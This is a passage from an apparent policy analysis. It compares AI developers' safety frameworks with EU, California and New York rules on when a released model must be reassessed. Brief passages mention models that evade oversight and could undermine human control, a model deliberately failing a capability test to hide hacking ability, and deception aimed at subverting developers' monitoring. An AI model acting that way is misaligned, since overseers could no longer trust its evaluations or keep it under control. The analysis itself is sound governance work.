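Another gap in Google's policy concerns scaffolds. Google defines model versions by their training, so if it connected an old Gemini model to a much better agent program of its own, it would have a new product but not obviously a new version of the model. OpenAI's policy covers significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, so a powerful new feature could at least lead OpenAI to revisit an old report.

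Old models may fall outside the policy. Google defines frontier models as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models," and a model that was Google's best one year may be well behind the next. Google does not specify whether it applies this definition only at release, which would keep the model covered, or reapplies it later, in which case the model would eventually drop out. Google also says it "may" check models that are not on the frontier for material increases in capability. This probably refers to smaller new models, though it would allow Google to check an old one.

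### What alert thresholds can do

A critical capability assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, as a buffer in case a model reaches that level before the next assessment.

In the example above, suppose Google had set the alert threshold for those hacking tasks at 50%. Version 1 scored 40% in March, so it triggered no alert, but it reaches the threshold when it scores 58% in September. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google writes that it "will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" and analyse the risk. Google then uses the results to plan a response, which will usually include mitigations.

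Google's promise to assess how close a model is to a critical level is the best argument that it has committed itself to reopening a determination. Google does this in a critical capability assessment, and the promise applies to "a model", released or not. The promise is also firmer than the two-part test, because it applies whether or not version 2 is better than version 1.

However, the promise applies only once somebody has the score. Google may run early warning evaluations more often if progress is shrinking its safety buffer, but it doesn't commit to running them on old models. In the example, it learned about version 1 only because its testers wanted a fair comparison.

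Alerts are also less useful for the models that most need them, which are those that came close to a critical level before release. Such a model may already have reached the alert threshold, in which case Google would have investigated it, judged it to be below the critical level and released it. If a better scaffold later raises the model's score, it is unclear whether Google would have to investigate again, because the model had already passed the threshold. Google can also respond to an alert by moving the threshold, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Under version 3.0, it might have responded in such cases by adding further capability assessments.

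The glossary gives some support to a narrower reading of the arrangement. It describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL" and explains alert thresholds by the speed of capability progress. Google seems to have designed the thresholds mainly to warn it about the next model. But the wording of the promise also covers a released model that scores above an alert threshold, and it would be odd to prepare for a future model while ignoring one that customers already have.

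The width of the buffer is hard for outsiders to judge, because it should depend on how long Google expects to wait before the next assessment, and Google no longer gives an interval. An unchanged model may never be assessed again, in which case the buffer has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as the model is on sale.

Google tries to allow for some of these improvements in advance. In its evaluations, it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it also tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google first mentioned inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, in version 3.1. The addition matters for hacking, given AISI's results with larger token budgets. Google also acknowledges that other people may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than it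 does, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. But this approach relies on a forecast made at the time of the assessment, and Google has no procedure for revisiting the assessment when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### A safety case only for models above the threshold

Under its policy's clause on post-deployment processes, Google "may" revise its residual risk assessment, safety case and mitigations based on what it learns from monitoring a released model, including from incidents. The residual risk assessment records how much risk remains once Google has applied its protections. The safety case is an argument, set out so that others can assess it, that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" to the responsible governance body for review.

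If Google's staff substantially revise a safety case, somebody senior must review it, but the revision itself is optional. If they read an alarming report and leave the safety case unchanged, they have nothing to submit for review.

The larger problem is that most of these documents do not exist for models that Google has judged to be below the thresholds. Flynn and colleagues likewise write that Google conducts safety case reviews when a model has reached a critical level.

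| Google's determination | Residual risk assessment | Safety case | What Google may update after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every level | No | No | Neither document exists |
| At a tracked level only | Yes | No | The residual risk assessment and mitigations |
| At a critical level | Yes | Yes | Both documents and the mitigations |

For misuse, the clause is therefore strongest for models that have already reached the highest level. Google has only one critical level each for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (which it treats as one area). Once a model has reached the critical level in one of these areas, new evidence can show that the safeguards are too weak, but it can't move the model any higher. Reassessment matters most for a model wrongly placed below all the levels, but Google has written no document about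 such a model that the clause would cover.

Tracked levels, which Google introduced in version 3.1, narrow this gap for weapons. A model at the tracked level for weapons is fairly capable, and Google will have a residual risk assessment to revise if somebody shows that the model is more dangerous than Google thought. But Google would not have to send the revision to a governance body, because that duty covers only safety cases. An outsider might also struggle to argue that the model belonged at the critical level. The two definitions differ mainly in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google doesn't explain the difference.

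Google DeepMind's policy has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, so it treats a model just below the cyber threshold the same as one that can barely write a program.

The other tracked level is for stealth and situational awareness. It covers models that understand their own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. For models at this level, Google promises "periodic" residual risk assessments that take the model's capabilities into account. This is the only repeated assessment of a model that Google firmly commits to in the policy. Google hasn't published a schedule for these assessments, and they apply only after it has determined that a model is at this level.

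Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) suggested that developers could make a safety case for a model by arguing that it had not reached a critical level and so could not substantially undermine human control. The suggestion concerned only deceptive AI systems. If Google had extended it to weapons and hacking, each model judged to be below a threshold would have had a written argument whose assumptions new evidence could contradict.

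### A level that a model can reach through use

An unchanged model could later reach one of Google's critical levels for AI research even if its original assessment was perfect. A model meets "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates as a result.

This level depends on what people have done with a model as well as what it can do, so a model that nobody has used yet cannot have met it. Google might correctly place a model below the level at release, then find a year later that its researchers had come to use the model so much in their work that progress had sped up. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress. Version 3.0 dropped "can", so a model that could speed up progress no longer qualifies until somebody has used it to do so.

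Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts are becoming automated. That finding could become outdated even if Argon doesn't change. Google's staff would probably notice, because Google may use information about its own progress to judge whether a model is near this level. But the policy does not tie a new assessment to changes in how much Google's researchers rely on a released model.

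Google's report on Argon also has a section on monitoring after launch. The section is in the chapter on safety and security mitigations, alongside enforcement against users' accounts, while the capability assessments are in a separate chapter. This arrangement resembles the framework's, in which Google hopes to use lessons from monitoring to improve its "tools, training, processes, policies, and response efforts". That list would cover an improved filter, but it doesn't include revising a capability determination.

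### From fixed intervals to new versions

Google published four editions of the framework in 23 months, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The rules about when to test a model changed with each edition.

| Version | When Google would assess a model | Safety case after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | An aim: every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | No general rule on updates |
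| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", for its most powerful models | "Will be updated" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Before first release, then for new versions with a meaningful increase in capability | "May be updated" if monitoring shows a need |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Before first release, then for new versions that meet both parts of the test | "May be updated" as a result of monitoring |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to test models at intervals much like those in Anthropic's first policy. The compute interval could not trigger new tests of an unchanged model, because its training is over. The three-month interval might have, depending on what "fine-tuning progress" meant. If it meant that the field had found better ways to fine-tune models, a released model would have been due for new tests each quarter. If it meant that Google had spent three months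 training a particular model further, the interval would have covered only models in development. The intervals may never have had much effect, because Google planned to put the framework into practice by early 2025 and had replaced them with the word "regularly" by February 4 of that year.

Version 2.0 also limited the regular tests to Google's most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. Older models would presumably stop being among the most powerful as new ones arrived. But for models at a critical level, Google DeepMind made a firmer promise than its current one. It said it would update the safety case after deployment, through deliberate attacks on the safeguards and revised ideas about the threats.

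Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) introduced the test for when a new version of a model needs another risk assessment. A meaningful increase in capability was then enough to require one, and Google's reason was that the increase might affect its earlier justification. Version 3.1 made that reason a second condition, so Google can now accept that a new version is materially better and still decide against another full assessment.

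Version 3.0 said that Google did not need to repeat the steps of a risk assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". This suggests that Google would need to repeat them once the previous assessment was no longer appropriate, whatever the cause. However, the phrase is only an aside, and it is missing from version 3.1.

Under version 3.0, Google would stop assessing new versions of a model once it had retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 removes that end point, so an updated version of an older model can still need an assessment. The change does not affect older models that Google leaves unchanged.

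### Who would decide, and what would follow?

A researcher with evidence about an old Gemini model would struggle to tell who at Google could reopen the determination. Version 2.0 named three councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, that might approve a response plan. The current version refers to "the appropriate governance function" and to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this section for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

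Google reviews the framework itself at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The discovery that a released model had been above a critical level for months might well qualify as such grounds. Google could then change its tests or thresholds, but because the review is of the framework, it would not strictly require a new determination about the model.

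If Google moved a released model up to a critical level, the policy would give little guidance about customers already using it. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 mentioned putting deployment on hold when protections were not ready. Since version 3.0, Google has required a governance body to approve the risk before an external deployment, but this requirement doesn't address a model already on sale. Google also aims to tell government authorities when a model at a critical level, whether new or already released, poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

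Google could also become less likely to act as time passes. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. A year after release, competitors may offer models that are just as capable and less well protected. Google could then determine that its old model had been above the critical level since release, but conclude that keeping it on sale added little risk. Competitors' models would not affect the determination itself, because Google measures misuse capabilities against a world without generative AI.

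### What each kind of discovery would set off

Google's commitment to reopen a determination is strongest when its testers find a better elicitation method. If they try the method on a released model and its score passes an alert threshold, Google has promised to assess how close the model is to the critical level. This commits Google to reopening the determination, at least where the model had not reached the alert threshold before. But Google can avoid this duty, without acting in bad faith, by using the new method only on new models.

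Google relies almost entirely on the forecast it makes at release to account for new scaffolding. A scaffold built by Google or an outsider doesn't create a new version of the model, so the two-part test doesn't apply. If the forecast was too low, Google would most likely find out by chance, for instance when it ran an old model beside a new one.

Google's obligations after a user discovers a dangerous capability depend on the level it had assigned the model. At a critical level, Google may update the safety case and must have any material update reviewed. At the tracked level for weapons, it may revise its residual risk assessment. Below every level, it has promised only to consider external evaluations and its own monitoring "as appropriate". Alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores, so a very convincing report could conceivably be enough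 to reach one. Otherwise, if a customer showed that a Gemini model judged to be below the cyber threshold could break into well-defended networks, Google could block the customer's account and improve its filters without changing its determination.

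## Does the law require what the policies leave open?

In Europe, the law mostly requires reassessment. A company that sells an advanced model in the EU and follows the EU's code of practice must assess the model again if it has good reason to think that its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds, even if the model hasn't changed. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Whether a company must reassess a released model there depends largely on what it has promised to do.

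### The EU's duty to update a Model Report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it gives little detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies that detail in a chapter on safety and security. Providers that follow the Code must always consider four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

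By the time it places a model on the market, a provider must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report also lists the conditions under which the provider can foresee that this justification would fail. After release, the provider must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

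1. One of the listed conditions has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
5. Developments have undermined the validity of the provider's tests, materially improved the best evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

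(Affordances are what a model's setting allows it to do, such as use tools or draw on computing power.)

An update requires a new risk assessment, as it does under OpenAI's governance framework. The provider must have defined capability-based tiers for all four listed risks, so it has to judge again which tier the model has reached.

The provider can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still sound, but its new tests must meet current standards. Those tests have to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the scaffolds and tools the provider expects people to use with the model. If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, it must add mitigations, assess the model again, and restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The three companies' policies contain no comparable promise about a model already on sale.

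### Which discoveries count?

The examples mention tools and inference compute by name, but not elicitation. The fifth example still covers elicitation, because under the Code a state-of-the-art evaluation includes state-of-the-art elicitation. The last part of that example is broader. If a customer shows, by any method, that a model can do something its testers thought it couldn't, that suggests the assessment was inaccurate.

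The Code also covers scaffolds built by outsiders, whereas it was doubtful whether such software could change a model's "deployment conditions" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Code's glossary defines the use of a model as use by the provider "or other actors", so a provider can't dismiss a popular scaffold because somebody else built it. OpenAI's summary of this duty in its governance framework omits inference compute and better evaluation methods, but OpenAI has signed the Code, which includes both.

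CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers carry out the full risk process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating it. Those will be the usual occasions, but the Code expressly includes the grounds for updating a Model Report as further occasions, and several of those can arise without any decision by the provider.

It is less clear how much evaluation methods must improve before the duty applies. Read literally, the duty makes any material improvement a ground for updating the report on every covered model. That would be a heavy burden, and a provider could argue that the improvement must also undermine its reasons for accepting a particular model's risks. The provider probably has the better argument for a model far below every tier, but it would struggle to justify ignoring a much stronger test for a model it had judged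 to be just below one.

The duty also concerns the model's overall risk, so a provider whose safeguards were already strong enough may not have to update the report.

### Monitoring and outside testers

A provider has to look for evidence to find grounds for an update, and the company policies are weakest on this point. The Code requires a provider to monitor a model from its market release until its retirement, partly to learn whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as bug bounties, user feedback, support for independent research, and monitoring software repositories and public forums. A provider that monitored repositories and forums would probably notice an important new scaffold.

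The Code also requires providers to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, which OpenAI's governance framework leaves optional. Providers choose the trigger points for these evaluations and justify them in their frameworks. The trigger points can depend on time, inference compute or affordances, among other things. A provider could therefore choose trigger points that rarely require it to retest an old model.

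A provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The second version matters most for finding hidden capabilities, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of this is required for a model that the provider considers at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

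### Deadlines and the six-monthly update

Under the Code, a provider that changes a model must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version. When a discovery concerns an unchanged model, the provider should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for the update. Once the provider has approved the update internally, it has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

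Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. A provider that started testing at once, approved the update as soon as the tests ended, and used all five days to send it would take:

20 + 5 = 25 business days, or about five weeks

A provider could reasonably take longer, especially if it had to commission laboratory work. If the AI Office agrees, the provider can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days, as long as it sends an interim version immediately. Customers may keep using the model in the meantime, unless the provider has already concluded that the risks are unacceptable or soon will be.

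Even without a new discovery, a provider must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, and this update also requires a full risk assessment. The Code has the same three exceptions as OpenAI's framework, but its first is narrower. It applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", whereas OpenAI's applies if capabilities have not *materially* changed. If people now run an old model with better tools and ten times the computation, its affordances have arguably changed, even though its weights are the same.

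Under the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, a provider compares a model with a reference model whose risks it has already accepted. If a discovery shows that the reference model is not safe, the provider has six months to find another one or carry out every part of the assessment it had skipped. An error about one model therefore can't exempt the models compared with it indefinitely, whereas it might under OpenAI's rule for compressed and distilled copies.

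Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers more time, until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

### What signing means, and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

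Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers either way. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories do so. A company that hasn't signed has to demonstrate compliance some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, though. A signatory that breaks the Code is not automatically fined, because the Commission would first have to find a breach of the Act. If the signatory had ignored strong evidence about a released model, that finding would be easier to make.

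The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Act's panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission could then test the model itself, even if the provider won't reassess it.

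So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office's follow-up questions covered how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

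Those cases may not settle much about released models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. A provider could hardly make that argument about a model it was selling. Proof is likely to be the harder problem, because the provider holds most of the evidence about what it knew and when. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

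### California: a company must keep its own promises

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it since January 1, 2026. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes these developers as those with annual revenues above $500 million.

Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists several of the ten subjects that the framework must cover. Two of the ten come close to reassessment. A developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it revisits and updates the framework, including what triggers an update and how it decides that it has "substantially modified" a model. Neither subject includes reassessment of an unchanged model, because the first applies at the time of deployment and the second concerns the framework itself.

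Substantial modification also matters for transparency reports, which summarise a model's risk assessments. A developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides what counts as substantial, but it would be hard to argue that a company had modified its model because somebody else found a better prompt.

The law requires regular risk reports only on large developers' internal use of models, not on the models that customers use. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

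SB 53's strongest support for reassessment is therefore its requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to retest its released models with new scaffolds, California's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a cautious company a reason to write "may" instead of "will". OpenAI uses a single document for both California and the EU, so breaking its promise to reassess models sold in Europe might also violate California law, though no court has tested that argument.

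SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that learned that an old model was above a threshold would risk violating this rule if it kept telling customers that the model was below it. The law protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the developer's original statement would probably be protected. It is uncertain whether leaving an outdated report online counts as repeating the statement.

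### Is a capability reportable before it does harm?

Under the EU Code, a provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. None of these deadlines applies when a researcher shows in a laboratory that a model could help cause such harm, because the demonstration is not an incident.

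The finding can still reach the AI Office through the Model Report. If it is serious enough to undermine the provider's justification, the provider must reassess the model and send the AI Office the result. A near miss can also be grounds for an update. The AI Office would learn of the capability weeks after the provider did. The public might not learn of it at all, because providers have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

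California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

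A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only the last of the four can occur without harm. It excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit deception, but it might cover a model that deliberately failed an ordinary capability test. If a developer discovered after release that a model had hidden its hacking ability in this way, the developer would arguably have to tell the state. It would not have to do so if testers had missed the ability only because they used a poor scaffold.

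The threshold for the second kind of incident is very high. Catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, for cyberattacks, the definition covers only models that act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed an old model through an intrusion that caused $200 million in damage, the incident would meet neither the damage threshold nor the oversight condition. According to the California State Assembly, the definition also excludes information that is available in much the same form from other public sources, so advice no better than a textbook's would not count.

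Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state. They may never see what a company has reported, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

### New York and Seoul

New York's amended RAISE Act, like California's law, relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and it adds no general duty to reassess an unchanged model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department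 of Financial Services will oversee developers.

The commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 are broader but have no legal force. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the time after release, and to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. They also promised to set out what they would do if a model's risks reached one. A company that never reassessed a released model would find it hard to argue that it had kept the first promise, but the commitments set no interval for reassessment and give nobody the power to enforce it.

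### The rules and the three kinds of discovery

The table shows what each set of rules requires for an unchanged model that its developer has released.

| Rules | Duty to monitor | Duty to reassess after better elicitation or new scaffolding | Duty to reassess after user discovery | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | The same | "Reasonable" time, then five business days to send the update | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act |
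| California's SB 53 | For critical safety incidents | Only if the developer's framework promises it | The same | None for reassessment; 15 days to report an incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | None for reassessment; 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
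| Seoul commitments | Yes, in general terms | A general promise to assess risks throughout a model's life | The same | None | None |

In Europe, the duty to reassess is easiest to apply when the provider's own researchers find a better elicitation method and try it on the old model, because the provider then has the evidence and the expertise to judge it. The duty is harder to apply to a new public scaffold, because monitoring should alert the provider to it, but the provider chooses when to test an older model with it.

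A provider may doubt a user's report of a dangerous capability or prefer not to investigate it. In Europe, the user can also go to the AI Office, which according to Mätzler now has a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a separate channel for whistleblowers. A provider that sets aside a detailed report therefore risks the AI Office receiving the same report.

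## What do "if we learn" and "new information" require?

The phrase "if we learn" does not appear in any of the three policies now in force, or in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. "New information" does appear, but never as a reason to redo a released model's capability determination. In 2023, Anthropic applied the phrase to the definitions of its safety levels, and it now applies it to past decisions to deploy models inside the company. OpenAI applies it to the list of dangers it tracks.

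The policies also contain about a dozen similar phrases, such as "reasonable evidence" and "if it becomes apparent". These phrases are easy to misread because a condition that sounds demanding can lead to a review of something other than the model.

### Seven questions about a trigger

A hypothetical policy might say, "If we learn that a released model is more capable than we thought, we will reassess it." This promise to reopen a determination is less firm than it sounds, because it leaves seven questions open.

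1. **What event sets it off?** The developer has to learn something. The publication of a new scaffold or a customer's complaint would not be enough unless the developer drew the right conclusion from it.
2. **How sure must the developer be?** "Learn that" suggests that the developer must accept the fact as true. A strong suspicion would not count.
3. **Must the developer go looking?** No.
4. **What does the developer review?** "It" is the model, so presumably the determination. In a real policy it could instead be the tests, the list of risk categories, a report or the safeguards.
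5. **"Will", "may" or "aim to"?** "Will", which is a commitment.
6. **By when?** The clause sets no deadline, so a developer that took two years would not have broken it.
7. **What follows?** Nothing that the clause specifies. The developer could find that the model was above a threshold and go on selling it unchanged.

The invented clause is strong only on what the developer reviews and whether the review is mandatory. Most of the real phrases are weaker on at least one of these points.

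### New information about what?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to follow a set procedure when "modifying the current safety levels in response to new information". Modifying a level meant rewriting its definition, since the same sentence also mentions defining future levels and the procedure is the one for amending the policy, which needs the board's approval. A reader could instead take the promise to mean that Anthropic would move a model to a higher level when new evidence appeared, because the document elsewhere calls ASL-2 Anthropic's "current safety level".

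Anthropic used the phrase a second time for a model in training that passed a warning test which turned out to be too strict. The company would then build new tests that took account of "this new information", which in this case made the model look safer. In a footnote, Anthropic also allowed a model's level to fall from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, though not because rival language models offered the same help. So the policy allowed an unchanged model's level to change, but not in the passages that mention new information. Only the clause on under-elicited models allowed a released model's level to rise.

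OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", which is the closest wording to "if we learn" in any current policy. A danger qualifies as a Tracked Category if it meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, OpenAI can measure the relevant ability, the harm would be severe, it was not possible in the same form with the tools of 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Evidence that a released model is better at hacking than OpenAI thought would not change the categories, because cybersecurity is already one of them. The promise is therefore more useful for addressing dangers that have no threshold yet than for correcting a mistaken determination about a danger that is already tracked.

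OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that do not yet meet all five criteria. It promises to periodically review the latest research on each category and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. It does not promise a similar review of the latest findings about its released models in the areas that have thresholds.

Anthropic's current policy uses "new information" only about past decisions to deploy models internally, which the company promises to revisit if "noteworthy new information" has come to light. Information can come to light without anyone at Anthropic looking for it, so the wording does not imply a search.

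Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to what Google learns from "post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. It does not use the phrase "new information".

### The phrases compared

The table applies the seven questions to the main phrases in the voluntary policies and in OpenAI's governance framework.

| Phrase | What sets it off | How sure | Must it search? | What it reviews | Verb | Deadline | What follows |
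|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: "in response to new information" | Any new information | Not stated | No | Definitions of the safety levels | Commits to a process | None | Possible change to the policy |
| Anthropic, 2023: "if it becomes apparent" | Signs that a deployed model was under-elicited | The model can "in fact" pass the tests | Unclear | Existing uses of the model | Will | None | No new customers |
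| Anthropic, 2023: "when informed of" a vulnerability | News of a jailbreak or detection failure in an ASL-3 model | It enables catastrophic harm | Must keep a reporting channel | Safeguards | Commits to | "Promptly" | A patch or other mitigation |
| Anthropic, 2026: "noteworthy new information" | Information that appears after an internal deployment | "Noteworthy" | No | The decision to deploy internally | Will | Next Risk Report | Discussion in the report |
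| Anthropic, 2026: "within 30 days of determining" | Its own finding about an internal model | The model "could" pose much greater risks | No | That model's risks | Will | 30 days | A published analysis |
| OpenAI, 2025: "when we learn significant new information" | Learning it | "Significant" | No | List of tracked dangers | Present tense ("we review") | None | Possible change to the list |
| OpenAI, 2025: "reassess our evaluations as needed" | New elicitation techniques | "As needed" | Yes, for techniques | Tests | Present tense | None | Better tests |
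| OpenAI, 2025: "reasonable evidence" | Signs that safeguards are failing | Reasonable evidence | Not in this clause | Safeguards | Will | None | Validation and review |
| OpenAI, 2026: "reasonable grounds to believe" | Case for accepting an EU-covered model's risks is undermined | Reasonable grounds | Not in this clause | The model's risks | Will, "as appropriate" | None | Risk assessment, then updated report |
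| OpenAI, 2026: "reason to believe" | A possible change in a model's risks | Reason to believe | No | Need for mitigations or an updated report | May | None | Light tests |
| Google, 2026: "reaches an alert threshold" | A score or other evidence | Threshold reached | May test more often | Distance from the critical level | Will | None | Response plan |
| Google, 2026: "as a result of post-market monitoring" | Findings from monitoring | Not stated | Monitoring "as appropriate" | Risk assessment, safety case, mitigations | May | None | Updated documents |
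| Google, 2026: "reasonable grounds to believe" | The policy, or Google's adherence to it, is undermined | Reasonable grounds | No | The policy | Will | None | Possible change to the policy |

OpenAI and Google both use the phrases "reasonable grounds to believe" and "materially undermined" to describe what triggers a review, but OpenAI must then reassess a model, while Google must review its policy. Someone searching the documents for strong wording could easily think the two promises are equivalent.

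Only two of the current phrases, OpenAI's promise about models covered by the EU AI Act and Google's promise about alert thresholds, can firmly commit a company to reassessing a released model's capabilities. Neither requires the company to collect the evidence that would trigger the reassessment.

The only numerical deadline is Anthropic's 30 days, which begin only once the company makes its own determination. In 2023 Anthropic also suggested fixing jailbreaks of ASL-3 models within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If an attacker would need eight weeks to cause such harm with a jailbreak, Anthropic would have four weeks to fix it. This is a sensible way to set a deadline because it depends on how soon harm could occur rather than on a fixed number of days, but no company has applied it to evidence about capabilities.

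### How sure is sure enough?

The lowest standard of evidence in any of the phrases is "reason to believe", which OpenAI also uses in its rule on distilled and compressed models.

"Reasonable evidence" and "reasonable grounds" require somewhat more, but they are objective standards, so a company cannot avoid them by refusing to believe a report that would convince most experts. A company has the most control over a standard based on "determining", because nobody outside the company can make the determination for it.

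"If it becomes apparent" seems to require near-certainty, and it leaves open to whom it must be apparent. But for one danger, autonomous self-replication, Anthropic had made the standard concrete. It listed five example tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads a language model agent across a network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the evaluation threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, which meant three of the five. An outsider who got a deployed Claude model to complete three of them would have had a strong argument that Anthropic must stop selling the model to new customers. Anthropic was still developing its tests for weapons, so an outsider had a much less definite standard to test a model against.

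A model's result on such a test can also change without any new method. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 10% of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that it passes a ten-try test is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

About one time in three, testers would record a failure and then see the same model pass when they repeated the test. The pass would be new information about the model, even though nobody had improved the elicitation.

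### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and a duty to inquire

Lawyers distinguish between what a company knows and what it should have known. Suppose that in September somebody publishes a scaffold that makes models much better at hacking. A developer's researchers try it on their newest model and see a large improvement, but nobody tries it on a model from March that the company still sells.

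A company has *actual knowledge* of a fact once the relevant people have learned it. In this example, the company does not actually know that the March model has become more dangerous, because nobody has checked.

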